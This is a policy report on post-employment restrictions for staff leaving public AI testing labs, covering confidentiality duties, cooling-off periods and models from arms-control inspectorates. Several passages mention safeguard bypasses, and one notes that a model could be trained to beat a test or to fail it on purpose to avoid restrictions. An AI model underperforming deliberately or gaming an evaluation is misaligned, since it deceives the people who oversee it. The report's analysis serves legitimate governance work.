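# Post-employment restrictions for researchers leaving public labs with access to sensitive AI models

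## Why public AI labs restrict what staff do after they leave

Post-employment restrictions limit what people may do after they leave a job. Governments apply them to officials who regulate private companies, buy from them or know their secrets, because these officials may later work for those companies. Researchers at public AI labs, which are government or international bodies that study or test advanced AI models, are in a similar position. They see things that AI companies show to very few outsiders, and those companies are among the most likely next employers for people with their skills.

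### What staff at a public lab see

The British government launched the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It had about 200 staff in June 2026, over 100 of them technical, according to its job advert *Director AISI*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Both get much of their information through access agreements, which are contracts that let a public lab test a company's models or see its internal data.

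CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse, for example, to help someone build a weapon. Testers need these modified versions to find out what the model could do for a determined attacker.

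The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, enforces a law, the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The staff who test the models gain much the same kind of knowledge whether access is voluntary or mandatory.

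Some of that knowledge consists of model test results that neither the lab nor the company has published. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert describes a team that builds automated attacks on safeguards and shares its findings with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. One researcher on such a team could know working attacks on the models of three competitors.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Much testing does not require a copy, since staff can send prompts to a model that stays on the company's computers. A departing tester is therefore more likely to leave with knowledge than with a copy of the model, and knowledge is harder to get back.

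### Why many could move to a company

Public labs often hire for short periods. The AI Office expects to fill about 40 enforcement posts during 2027, including some for running model evaluations. The initial contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). AISI has asked for commitments longer than one year. In one advert, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, it asks applicants to be available for at least 24 months. It also expects its next director to stay three years, though this is not binding.

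Private labs can also pay researchers far more. AISI's red-team researchers earn between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that scale, the employer's pension contribution adds about £21,600, since about half the package is an allowance that doesn't count towards the pension. Anthropic's listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* offered £250,000 to £270,000, plus equity, for a safety research post. A later listing for the role, Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, gives a range of £260,000 to £370,000. Even £250,000 is about one and a half times the most AISI offered for its own director, £162,500. Shares can widen the gap much further. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on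 average*.

Job adverts show the incentive to move but not how many people do. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the AI Security Institute (AISI), became its chief scientist, and after about two years announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit research organization. Researchers also move from companies to public labs, and AISI's *Research Scientist, AISI* advert mentions senior researchers who came from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Rules for leavers have to fit a small field in which people move between public labs and other employers more than once.

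### Three dangers and their usual remedies

British officials work from a list of three concerns, which the Civil Service Commission's *Advice Letter Michael Potter Advisory Board Member UKAI* (2026) sets out in the case of an official joining an AI trade body. An official may be influenced by the prospect of a reward, may exploit access to information, or may give a new employer improper influence. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* group these concerns slightly differently, placing contacts and sensitive information under one heading. For a public lab, it is better to treat contacts and sensitive information separately, because different rules cover them.

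**Disclosing or using secrets.** A leaver might tell a new employer what a rival's unreleased model can do, or which attack gets past its safeguards. The lab also has secrets of its own, such as which tests it plans to run. A company that knows this can prepare a model to pass them without making it safer. The usual remedy is a confidentiality duty, which forbids the person to disclose non-public information learned at work. Stricter forms also forbid using it. In research, someone who knows that a rival's training method failed can steer a new employer away from it without explaining why, and a duty that covers only disclosure would not prevent this. The Commission's condition for Potter covered both disclosure and use.

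**Staff may favour a future employer** while they still work at the lab. A tester who hopes for a job at a company might soften a report on its model, or skip a test that the model would probably fail, even if the company has made no offer. The remedy is a rule on conflicts of interest, which are private interests, including a hoped-for job, that could affect or appear to affect how someone does official work. The standard response to a conflict is recusal, which means removing the person from the affected work.

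Recusal works badly when a conflict of interest affects most of the job. Matt Clifford, who chaired the British public research funder ARIA, took a post at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah, who heads the parliamentary committee on science, asked the government whether a conflict could ever be "too significant to be managed through recusal" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford gave up the chair after five days (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026).

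Former staff could use their old contacts to influence the lab for a new employer, since lab staff may respond to a former colleague when they would ignore a stranger. The employer might want the lab to delay a publication or give early notice of its next round of tests. The usual remedy is a rule that bars certain jobs or activities for a fixed time after the person leaves or last has access to sensitive information. This is called a cooling-off period. When Liam Booth-Smith, a former chief of staff to the prime minister, joined Anthropic, the committee that then vetted such moves by senior British officials barred him from lobbying the government for the company for two years. Its *Advice letter* still allowed the government to contact him.

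Suppose a researcher tests models from two rival companies, A and B. In March she finds an attack that breaks A's safeguards. In April, hoping for a job at B, she writes a lenient report on B's model. In June she leaves the lab for B. A confidentiality duty forbids her to pass on the attack, but it does not cover the lenient report, which reveals no secret. A conflict-of-interest rule would have taken her off B's model in April if she had disclosed that she wanted to work there, but it would not restrict how she uses what she knows or whom she contacts after she leaves. A six-month ban on working for B would delay her move, but it would not correct the report, and she would still remember the attack when the ban ended.

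A lab therefore needs to combine the remedies, but governments do not always apply all of them. According to DSIT, the UK science department, a British head of AI engineering joined Anthropic the day after leaving the job, with a confidentiality condition but no lobbying ban.

### The forms a restriction can take

The term "cooling-off period" covers several quite different rules, and people often confuse it with other measures that apply around the time someone leaves. The table lists the main ones.

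| Term | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Employer ban | A cooling-off rule that bars work for a named company or class of companies | Work for anyone outside the class |
| Matter ban | Allows the new job but bars work on listed cases, models or projects | Everything else at the new company, where the old lab cannot easily see who works on what |
| Lobbying ban | Bars a former employee from trying to influence the old employer for the new one | Technical work, including work that draws on secrets |
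| Notification duty | Requires the person to tell the former employer about a new job before starting it | The job itself, unless another rule forbids it |
| Non-compete clause | A contract term by which an employee agrees not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving | Employers that do not compete with the old one |
| Garden leave | Keeps a departing employee on the payroll, with no work and no access | Whatever the person already knows |

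Two of these restrictions, non-compete clauses and lobbying bans, fit a public lab less well than their names suggest. An AI company does not compete with the government body that tests it, so a non-compete clause copied from a company contract might not cover the moves that worry the lab. The lab would have to name the employers it wanted the clause to cover. The Civil Service Commission's *CSC Bars Glossary* (2025) explains that under British rules the Commission may let a former official who is under a lobbying ban keep talking to government about the new employer's normal business. For an AI company, dealing with the lab that tests its models could well count as normal business, so a former tester could run the company's side of that relationship without breaking the ban.

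### Who writes the rules

The authority to restrict national civil servants after they leave comes from the legislature, directly or indirectly. Congress wrote the main US post-employment restrictions into criminal law. In Britain, the Cabinet Office is responsible for the Business Appointment Rules, so ministers can change them without passing an Act. EU legislation sets the employment terms of the AI Office's contract staff, and the European Commission tells applicants that conflict-of-interest rules will apply to them.

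The member states of an international organization, rather than an ordinary legislature, adopt its basic staff regulations, and an executive head fills in the detail. At the United Nations, the General Assembly adopts the regulations and the Secretary-General fills in the detail. Such organizations usually also have immunity, which protects them and their staff from national courts for official acts unless the organization waives it. An international AI safety centre would need its members to agree on rules for leavers, and it could not assume that the host country's courts would be available to enforce them.

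The British rules apply to all civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts and those whom the government lends to other organizations. They do not list people on loan from outside employers. Restrictions on everyone else depend on a contract, and this group may be larger than it seems because labs borrow people. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* page indicates that the institute has staff on secondment, meaning on loan from another employer, and on consulting contracts. If a university researcher spends six months testing unreleased models and then goes to a company, the terms of the loan may be the only thing that binds them, so those terms must be written before the researcher's first day of access.

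### The case for and against restriction

One public-interest argument for restrictions is that they make companies more willing to give public labs access. Where a lab relies on voluntary agreements, a company that expects the lab's former staff to take its secrets to a rival has good reason to share less. The AI Office can demand access, but it too will learn more if companies volunteer information it did not think to request. Restrictions also protect the credibility of the results. If testers routinely move to companies they have just assessed, readers will wonder whether favourable reports were impartial, even when the testers did nothing wrong. That suspicion also hurts honest leavers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules* page, one aim of the British rules is to spare former officials unfair questioning of their integrity.

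But these restrictions can conflict with the right to choose one's work, which is included in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Researchers who specialize in frontier models have few possible employers, and a ban on joining AI companies could rule out most of them. The British government accepts a version of this argument. The Cabinet Office states that it is in the public interest for people with experience of public administration to be able to move into other sectors, and that "unjustified public concern" should not hinder them.

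The more practical objection is that restrictions make recruitment harder. Public labs already ask people to accept lower pay. A researcher who took a one-year contract at the AI Office and then faced a one-year employer ban would be shut out of the industry for as long as they had held the job, and a year away from current models is a long time in this field. People who came from companies may be especially unwilling to join if they cannot go back. The lab could protect its secrets very well but lack researchers good enough to discover anything worth protecting. If the rules are as hard to enforce as the UN has found its own to be, they would also mostly restrain people who would have behaved properly anyway.

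There is also a safety argument for letting staff move to AI companies. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People who can find such weaknesses are useful inside the companies that have to fix them. Irving, too, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that some safety research goes most smoothly within a company, such as work that needs full access to a leading model's internals. But he now thinks he was wrong to believe that most of the valuable work belonged there, and he sees far more scope for independent research. His account supports movement in both directions and doesn't show that a tester always does more good at a company than at a public lab. The effect depends a good deal on the new job, because a former tester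 who repairs safeguards makes the public safer, but one who coaches a model through the lab's next evaluation makes the public less safe.

These objections apply much more strongly to some rules than to others. A confidentiality duty leaves departing researchers free to take any job, although a strict ban on using what they learned can limit what they do in it. Recusal means the lab loses some of a researcher's time, but it has little effect on the researcher. An employer ban reduces researchers' pay and choice of jobs, may erode their skills, and keeps good testers out of companies that may need them. A lab that wants such a ban should be able to explain which secret or relationship it protects and why a narrower rule would not be enough.

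## Sorting what a departing researcher knows and how long it stays sensitive

A lab can't sensibly choose between a confidentiality duty, a matter ban and an employer ban until it has worked out what the departing researcher knows. Two people with the same job title may need quite different terms if one spent the year writing test questions and the other read three companies' internal research figures. The lab should list what the researcher knows and record, for each item, whether a person can remember it, who suffers if it leaks, what event makes it harmless and which restriction fits.

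| Information | Can a person remember it? | Who suffers from a leak | What ends the sensitivity | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | The developer, and the public if thieves remove the safeguards | The developer publishes the weights | Access control and theft law |
| Training methods and architecture | The main ideas, but not the code or every setting | The developer | Publication, or rivals finding the same method | Confidentiality duty that also covers use |
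| Held-out test questions | The design and some of the items | The lab, and anyone who relies on its results | The lab retires or publishes the test | Confidentiality duty, and new questions after a leak |
| Unpatched weaknesses in safeguards | Often, at least in outline | The public and the developer | A fix in every affected model, which the lab has checked | Prompt reporting, and a confidentiality duty with no fixed end |
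| Unreleased evaluation findings | The headline results | The developer | Publication by the lab or the company | Confidentiality duty |
| Release plans | Yes | The developer | Release, or a public cancellation | Confidentiality duty, including a ban on betting or trading |
| Comparisons between rival companies | Yes | Every company in the comparison, and the lab if companies stop cooperating | No single event; the value fades as companies change their models and methods | Cooling-off period |
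| The lab's own regulatory intentions | Yes | The lab, the public and companies that get no early warning | The lab announces or drops the plan | Confidentiality duty and lobbying ban |

The column on who suffers from a leak affects how strict a rule can reasonably be. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety-relevant information from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. A leaked training method reduces one company's lead, while a leaked way around a safeguard may injure people with no connection to the lab. A researcher therefore has little reason to object to keeping the latter secret for as long as it works.

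### Weights and other files

Nobody can memorize model weights. Reading out a trillion parameters at one per second would take more than 30,000 years. Taking weights means copying files, and a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter fills two terabytes. The lab can prevent or detect copying while the person still works there by limiting access, logging large transfers and closing accounts on the last day. If somebody copies the weights anyway, the law on theft and trade secrets applies whatever their next job is, and prosecutors have already brought criminal cases over copied AI secrets. Banning departing researchers from certain employers adds very little, since a thief can sell or publish the files without joining anyone.

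The same reasoning covers source code, complete test sets and records of model runs, and it also applies to people who never worked at the lab. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in March, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses.

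A departing researcher remembers some things that would help a thief, such as where the lab keeps its files, who has administrator rights and which login page has an unfixed security flaw. Most of this becomes useless if the lab changes its credentials and fixes known flaws when the researcher leaves.

### What METR's researchers saw at Anthropic

Training methods are harder to protect because the valuable part can be very short. One sentence is enough to reveal that a rival moved most of its computing power to one kind of training task and that the change worked.

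A recent assessment gives an idea of how much of this an evaluator can learn. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the two main stages of training, and forecasts of a future model's scores. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so its members would leave mostly with numbers and explanations.

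Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the METR team had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Some of the redacted material was difficult even to describe without revealing it. The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which the team read a private version of Anthropic's risk report.

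Researchers who wrote a redacted document still remember the evidence removed from it. A lab drawing up an inventory of what they know can start with the company's redactions, since these mark what the company least wants a rival to learn. The lab should still check them, because a company gains by redacting too much, and a departing researcher should not face a longer ban because an overcautious lawyer redacted harmless figures.

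There is also no standard set of terms. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began to give six METR employees access to its internal tools, with company equipment and workspace. Under that arrangement, the company cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). In an earlier exercise with four companies, each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the report (Backlist, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*).

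The same fact could be publishable under one agreement and confidential under another, so the inventory should record which access agreement covers each piece of information. Otherwise, a departing researcher who worked on several projects can't tell which agreement applies to what.

METR is a private nonprofit whose staff are not civil servants, but its experience is still relevant to public labs. It lists the AI Security Institute as a partner and provides technical assistance to the European AI Office.

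### What testers at the AI Security Institute knew

The British institute's most recent cyber tests involved a company's unreleased product more than its internal research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes tests of the two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. In every run that finished, both models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in.

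Some secrets expire quickly. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI launched the model later that month, and AISI published its results on 1 December. A tester who had left on 14 November would have known that a launch was coming, which was secret for only a few more days, and that the model could take over a hardened network, which became public 17 days after she left. A six-month employer ban to protect either fact would have outlasted the secret by more than five months.

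Her knowledge of Zero Energy itself would stay sensitive for longer. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and expects to test other companies' frontier models on it. A company that knew the layout could train a model to beat the test, or to fail on purpose and so avoid restrictions. The tester could not reproduce the whole network from memory, but she might remember the route that worked. That knowledge stops being sensitive when AISI retires the test. Until then, the security firm SpecterOps, which helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design, also have to keep it secret.

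Models can score very differently on old and new test items. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer items may be harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had seen the old ones. But if a lab can't rule this out, its test is much less useful, so it should treat unseen questions as a separate asset and keep some in reserve.

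Turning safeguards off also affects what testers learn. The Zero Energy team did not have to defeat OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so its members could have learned what the model can do without learning how an outsider might bypass them. Colleagues who attack safeguards know more about how to bypass them. Someone who has done both jobs knows which safeguards are weak and what the model can do without them. A lab can limit the number of such people by staffing the two kinds of work separately.

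### Secrets that end with an event

A former employee's duty to keep a safeguard weakness confidential should end only when the lab has confirmed the fix in every affected model that it can reasonably check. The lab should tell the former employee when that happens, because they could not find out alone without trying the attack. Companies do retest for old weaknesses, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods. But a fix in the newest model does not protect an older one that the company still offers, and a method that worked on one company's model may work on a rival's. If the weights are public, people can keep running the vulnerable copy indefinitely.

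Release plans stay sensitive only briefly, but they are very easy to give away. In an account of how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) warns its staff that confirming they *lack* access to something can reveal information by exclusion. It also warns them against forecasting on public prediction markets about topics they may have inside knowledge of. Both warnings still apply after someone leaves. An interviewer who asks whether a candidate has tried a rival's next model learns something from either a "yes" or a "no", so the only safe habit is to decline every such question in the same words.

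The lab's plans include the tests it intends to run, the advice it is preparing for ministers and, at a regulator such as the AI Office, the companies it may investigate. Advance notice lets a company prepare for an inspection or lobby against a rule before its competitors hear of it. A plan stops being secret when the lab announces it, but labs also drop plans without an announcement. Any duty that lasts until a particular event therefore needs a review date as well, or a former employee could remain bound by it years after the lab abandoned the plan.

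### Comparisons between rival companies

A company's own staff know its secrets better than any tester does, but they lack the view of its competitors that a public lab's staff can have. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network and reported that it completed the attack in three of ten attempts. AISI has since tested OpenAI's models on a harder network. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise.

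Much of the information about how companies' models compare is public. METR's internal policy lets staff repeat a published finding that one company's model outperformed another's, but says they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to a certain capability, because a listener could infer what they have seen in private. The sensitive part is what the published scores don't show, such as which company's monitoring misses bad behaviour, which company's next model is furthest ahead, and which approach several companies have each tried and abandoned.

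A confidentiality duty is weak here, even if it covers use as well as disclosure. Suppose a tester has seen that company A's monitoring catches a kind of failure that company B's misses. She joins B and, without mentioning A, argues for spending more on that kind of monitoring. Her new colleagues may think she has good judgement. A duty not to use the information forbids this, but nobody outside the meeting could tell, and she may not be able to separate what she learned about A from her general sense of what works. A matter ban that bars her from working on listed models doesn't solve the problem either, because the comparison is useful for nearly everything B builds.

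Post-employment rules have to cover this kind of knowledge because security measures cannot remove it from someone's memory, no announcement ends its sensitivity, and the harm depends on where the person goes next. A university post would raise little concern, but a job at any of the compared companies could harm the others. A cooling-off period gives the companies time to change their models and methods before the comparison reaches a competitor.

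The lab has its own reason to care, because it depends on companies granting access voluntarily. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Whatever Anthropic's reason was, the lab should not give it another one.

Comparisons may be worth less than this suggests. Anyone can test models once they are on sale, and AI companies constantly hire from one another, so each already knows something about its rivals. Testers also tend to see that one model does better without seeing why. These points are a good argument against a ban for every leaver, but they are less persuasive for someone who has read several companies' internal data. The inventory lets the lab distinguish that person from a researcher who tested one company's model through an ordinary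 chat window and so has no confidential comparison to share.

### Compiling the list before anyone leaves

It is better to build the inventory of what a departing researcher knows from records the lab already keeps than to start it at the exit interview. People forget what they read a year ago, and a researcher who wants a short ban has a reason to leave things out.

METR's system would make it fairly easy to inventory what a departing researcher knows. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and marks documents and chat channels accordingly. Only researchers evaluating a non-public model can generate or see its outputs, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". A lab that works this way can see which projects a person belonged to and when their access ended. Codenames also make the inventory safer to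 keep, since a plain list of the secrets each former employee knows would be very useful to anyone who wanted to recruit or bribe one.

Access records don't show what researchers learn from talking with colleagues, so the lab can ask the departing researcher to add anything important they learned that way. It should also let them dispute entries, because someone may have had permission to open a folder for a year and never looked at it.

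### How quickly a training secret ages

Training methods usually lose their value gradually, so the lab needs some idea of how fast. One rough guide is how quickly everyone else catches up. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the fall is steady, the cost drops by a factor of 13 to the power *m*/12 after *m* months, which is about 3.6 after six months and 8.5 after ten.

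Other estimates differ. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the annual fall at 5-fold to 10-fold for frontier models. An older analysis by Epoch AI found anything from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score. The same formula gives these results:

| Fall in cost per year | Fall after six months | Fall after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
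| 9-fold | 3-fold | 6.2-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 6.8-fold |
| 13-fold | 3.6-fold | 8.5-fold |
| 900-fold | 30-fold | 290-fold |

Suppose a tester learns of a method that lets company A reach a certain score at a third of its rivals' cost. If the rivals' costs fall 13-fold a year without the secret, they will match what A's cost was when the tester saw its data in about five months. If their costs fall 5-fold a year, it will take about eight. On this reasoning, a secret of that size would be worth much less six months after she left than on the day she left, and after ten months a rival might gain little from it.

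That conclusion holds only if the rivals' progress replaces the secret, which it may not. If A's method still helps on top of everything the rivals have discovered since, it could cut their costs to a third even after ten months or two years. The secret then keeps its value until somebody else finds it or A publishes it. Rivals also care more about reaching the next score than matching last year's, and a method may matter most for models nobody has built yet.

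The figures also track the cost of running a model on a test, whereas a training secret may save money or time in building it. Not every fall in price comes from better technology. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* separates technical progress from competition, which can lower prices only until suppliers have no more margin to give up. The pace of progress may also be changing. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. Faster progress would make secrets outdated sooner, but it could also help a rival exploit a new secret before that happens.

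The calculation is still useful as a check on very long bans. Anyone proposing to bar a researcher from the industry for three years to protect a training method should have to explain why the method would stay valuable and undiscovered for that long. A separate measure suggests a similar limit for testers' knowledge of a model's abilities. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Neither estimate applies to an unpatched weakness or an unused test question, which can be as sensitive after ten months as on the first day.

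A researcher's knowledge starts to age when she last sees fresh information, so the date of last access matters more than the leaving date. One EU rule counts its ten-month ban from the date of last access. If a lab moves a researcher to work on public models four months before she leaves, her newest training secrets are already four months old on her last day, and a ban that starts then would not count those four months.

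## Writing a confidentiality duty that outlasts the job

An inventory of what a researcher knows has no legal force until the researcher promises to keep those things secret. The most complete model for that promise comes from chemical weapons inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks whether countries obey the treaty banning such weapons, sends inspectors into private chemical plants. There they can see production methods and customer lists that are unrelated to weapons but would interest a competitor. Professional staff may serve at most seven years, according to the OPCW job advert *Head Confidentiality and Information Security*, so most of them will later need another employer.

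*The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco 1991) described how Western chemical industry associations supported the treaty in principle during the negotiations but insisted on protection for their business information. AI companies that grant access voluntarily have at least as much leverage to demand such protection.

### How the OPCW limits what its staff learn

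The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, or Confidentiality Annex, limits what the organization learns in the first place. The organization may require only the minimum information it needs for its work, and its agreements must specify that information as precisely as possible. Inspectors may not record anything they come across that is unrelated to their task.

For an AI lab, this means deciding in the access agreement which facts each test needs. A team that measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack needs to run the model but may not need to know how the company trained it. A company engineer may still mention the training method on a call while explaining an odd result. Under the OPCW rule, the tester would leave it out of her notes, so her colleagues wouldn't learn it from them, but she would still remember it. She should tell whoever keeps the lab's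 inventory that she heard something about training, without writing down what it was.

The formal description of each OPCW post also sets out how much confidential information its holder may see. The OPCW (2017) Policy on Confidentiality, which details the Annex, adds that nobody is entitled to see confidential information by rank alone. For the most sensitive of its three classes of information, the organization must put the scope of each person's access in writing, case by case. Under the same rule at an AI lab, a director who wanted to read one company's training data out of general interest would be refused, just as a junior tester would. This also helps the director, who will have fewer secrets to account for when leaving.

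The OPCW must notify a country at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that country. The country cannot veto clearance for most staff, though another part of the treaty lets it refuse individual inspectors. Other arms control systems have had different rules. According to Greco, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, needs a state's approval before it designates an inspector to work there. Under the 1987 INF Treaty on American and Soviet missiles, each side could strike any name from the other's list of inspectors for permanent monitoring at plant gates, but had to give a precise reason to remove inspectors on other missions.

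An AI company that learned testers' names in advance could point out that one of them had interviewed at a rival the week before. With a veto, it could also keep out whoever found the most flaws in its last model. Letting the company object with reasons, and the lab decide, avoids most of that danger. But 30 days' notice would be too slow for short pre-release tests like AISI's of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a lab would need to tell companies who is in a standing pool of testers well before any model arrives.

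The Policy also requires a register, organized by country, of staff whose duties give them regular access to confidential information. The OPCW must record each time someone consults a document or other medium that holds such information, and keep the record. Electronic systems need individual log-ins so that nobody can get in under a colleague's name. An AI lab would organize its register by company and could use it to compile much of its inventory.

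The OPCW's definition of information includes knowledge that a person only remembers, and information "expressed in relative or absolute terms". If a lab adopted the same definition, its confidentiality duty would cover a remembered comparison between two companies' monitoring systems as well as the test results behind it. The Policy counts consultants and other contracted personnel as staff. Outside experts must each accept a specific secrecy agreement that binds them individually. A public lab needs the same rule for researchers on loan, because civil service rules may not apply to them.

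### An endless duty and a five-year agreement

The Annex restricts people in two ways after they leave. Paragraph 7 forbids them to disclose confidential information to unauthorized persons "even after termination of their functions" and sets no end date. Paragraph 9 requires each staff member to enter into an individual secrecy agreement that lasts through employment and for five years afterwards. Staff accept a standard text, according to the OPCW's *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015).

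The better reading is that the duty of silence continues after five years and both obligations apply at once, because nothing in paragraph 9 limits paragraph 7. A former inspector could argue that the five-year period in the document she signed should prevail because it is the more specific promise. But the OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules*, which govern everyone's employment, repeat the ban on disclosure after leaving and set no end date. They also forbid staff to use such information to private advantage "at any time". Under the Policy, the information itself also stays classified indefinitely unless the country that supplied it named a shorter period.

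On this reading, the five-year agreement adds a personal promise for the years when the knowledge is freshest. The Director-General has to oversee these agreements. After an agreement expires, the organization can still rely on the general duty, but it would have to cite staff regulations that the person may not have read for a decade. A court case to enforce either the agreement or the general duty may depend on the Director-General waiving immunity.

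A public AI lab should avoid this overlap by writing a single duty tied to the end events in its inventory, which leaves less room for dispute.

The lab should also reverse the OPCW's default, under which a classification lasts indefinitely unless someone sets a period. The country that supplied the information must consent in writing before the OPCW can declassify it. An AI company with the same power would have little reason to consent. The access agreement should require the company to name an end event or a review date when it hands information over.

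### What other international bodies require

Most international organizations have a much shorter rule. UN staff regulation 1.2(i) forbids staff to pass on information from their official position that they "know or ought to have known" is not public (United Nations, *Amendments to the Staff Regulations and Rules*, 2023). The duty continues after they leave. The April 2024 edition lists no substantive change to this paragraph (United Nations, 2024). The words "ought to have known" are worth copying, because a former tester could not then excuse a leak by saying she had assumed the company had already published the score.

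Paragraph 1.2(g) of the UN's staff regulations forbids staff to use official knowledge for private gain, their own or anyone else's. But the sentence that extends the duty beyond the job is in 1.2(i), which covers disclosure. A former employee who exploits a secret without telling anyone can therefore argue that the regulations no longer forbid it.

Article 17 of the EU Staff Regulations, part of the European Union's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)* (1962), is narrower still. It forbids unauthorized disclosure during and after employment, unless the information is already public or accessible to the public, and does not mention use. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union adds a duty of professional secrecy that mentions information about companies, and it also outlasts the job and covers only disclosure. This matters for the AI Office, whose testers could see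 several companies' models.

The EU has a good way of making the duty known. The European Parliament's *Form 5.1 Confidentiality Declaration* (2019) has new staff, including temporary and contract staff, declare that they know Article 17 will still apply after they leave. People are more likely to read such a declaration before they start than in their last week, when they may already have accepted another job.

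An IAEA (2026) safeguards document forbids the agency's staff to disclose any commercial or industrial secret they learn through inspections, except to the Director General and authorized colleagues. The agency's staff regulations keep the duty of confidentiality in force after employment ends and, like the OPCW's, forbid staff to use unpublished information for private gain.

The European Patent Office has the plainest ban on using confidential information. Its examiners read about inventions before publication, so their position is similar to that of people who test unreleased models. Under the European Patent Convention, reproduced in IPPT's *Article 12*, they must "neither disclose nor make use of" professional secrets, even after their employment ends.

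| Rule | Disclosure after leaving | Use after leaving | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW staff regulations | Forbidden | Forbidden if to private advantage | None, though the separate secrecy agreement lasts five years |
| UN staff regulation 1.2 | Forbidden | No express ban | None |
| EU Staff Regulations, Article 17 | Forbidden | No ban | When the information becomes public |
| IAEA staff regulations | Forbidden | Forbidden if to private advantage | None |
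| European Patent Convention, Article 12 | Forbidden | Forbidden | None |

It is harder to establish how well these duties work. In 1991 Greco found that allegations of misconduct against IAEA staff had been few and not very significant. Thirty years later, Iran complained to the agency that leaks of confidential information, or unauthorized access to it, had been a critical problem for two decades. Iran's long dispute with the agency gave it reasons to press this complaint, and any leaks may not have come from former staff. Greco also warned that strict secrecy at the IAEA could deny the public the information it needed to trust the inspections.

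### Gaps in American and British law

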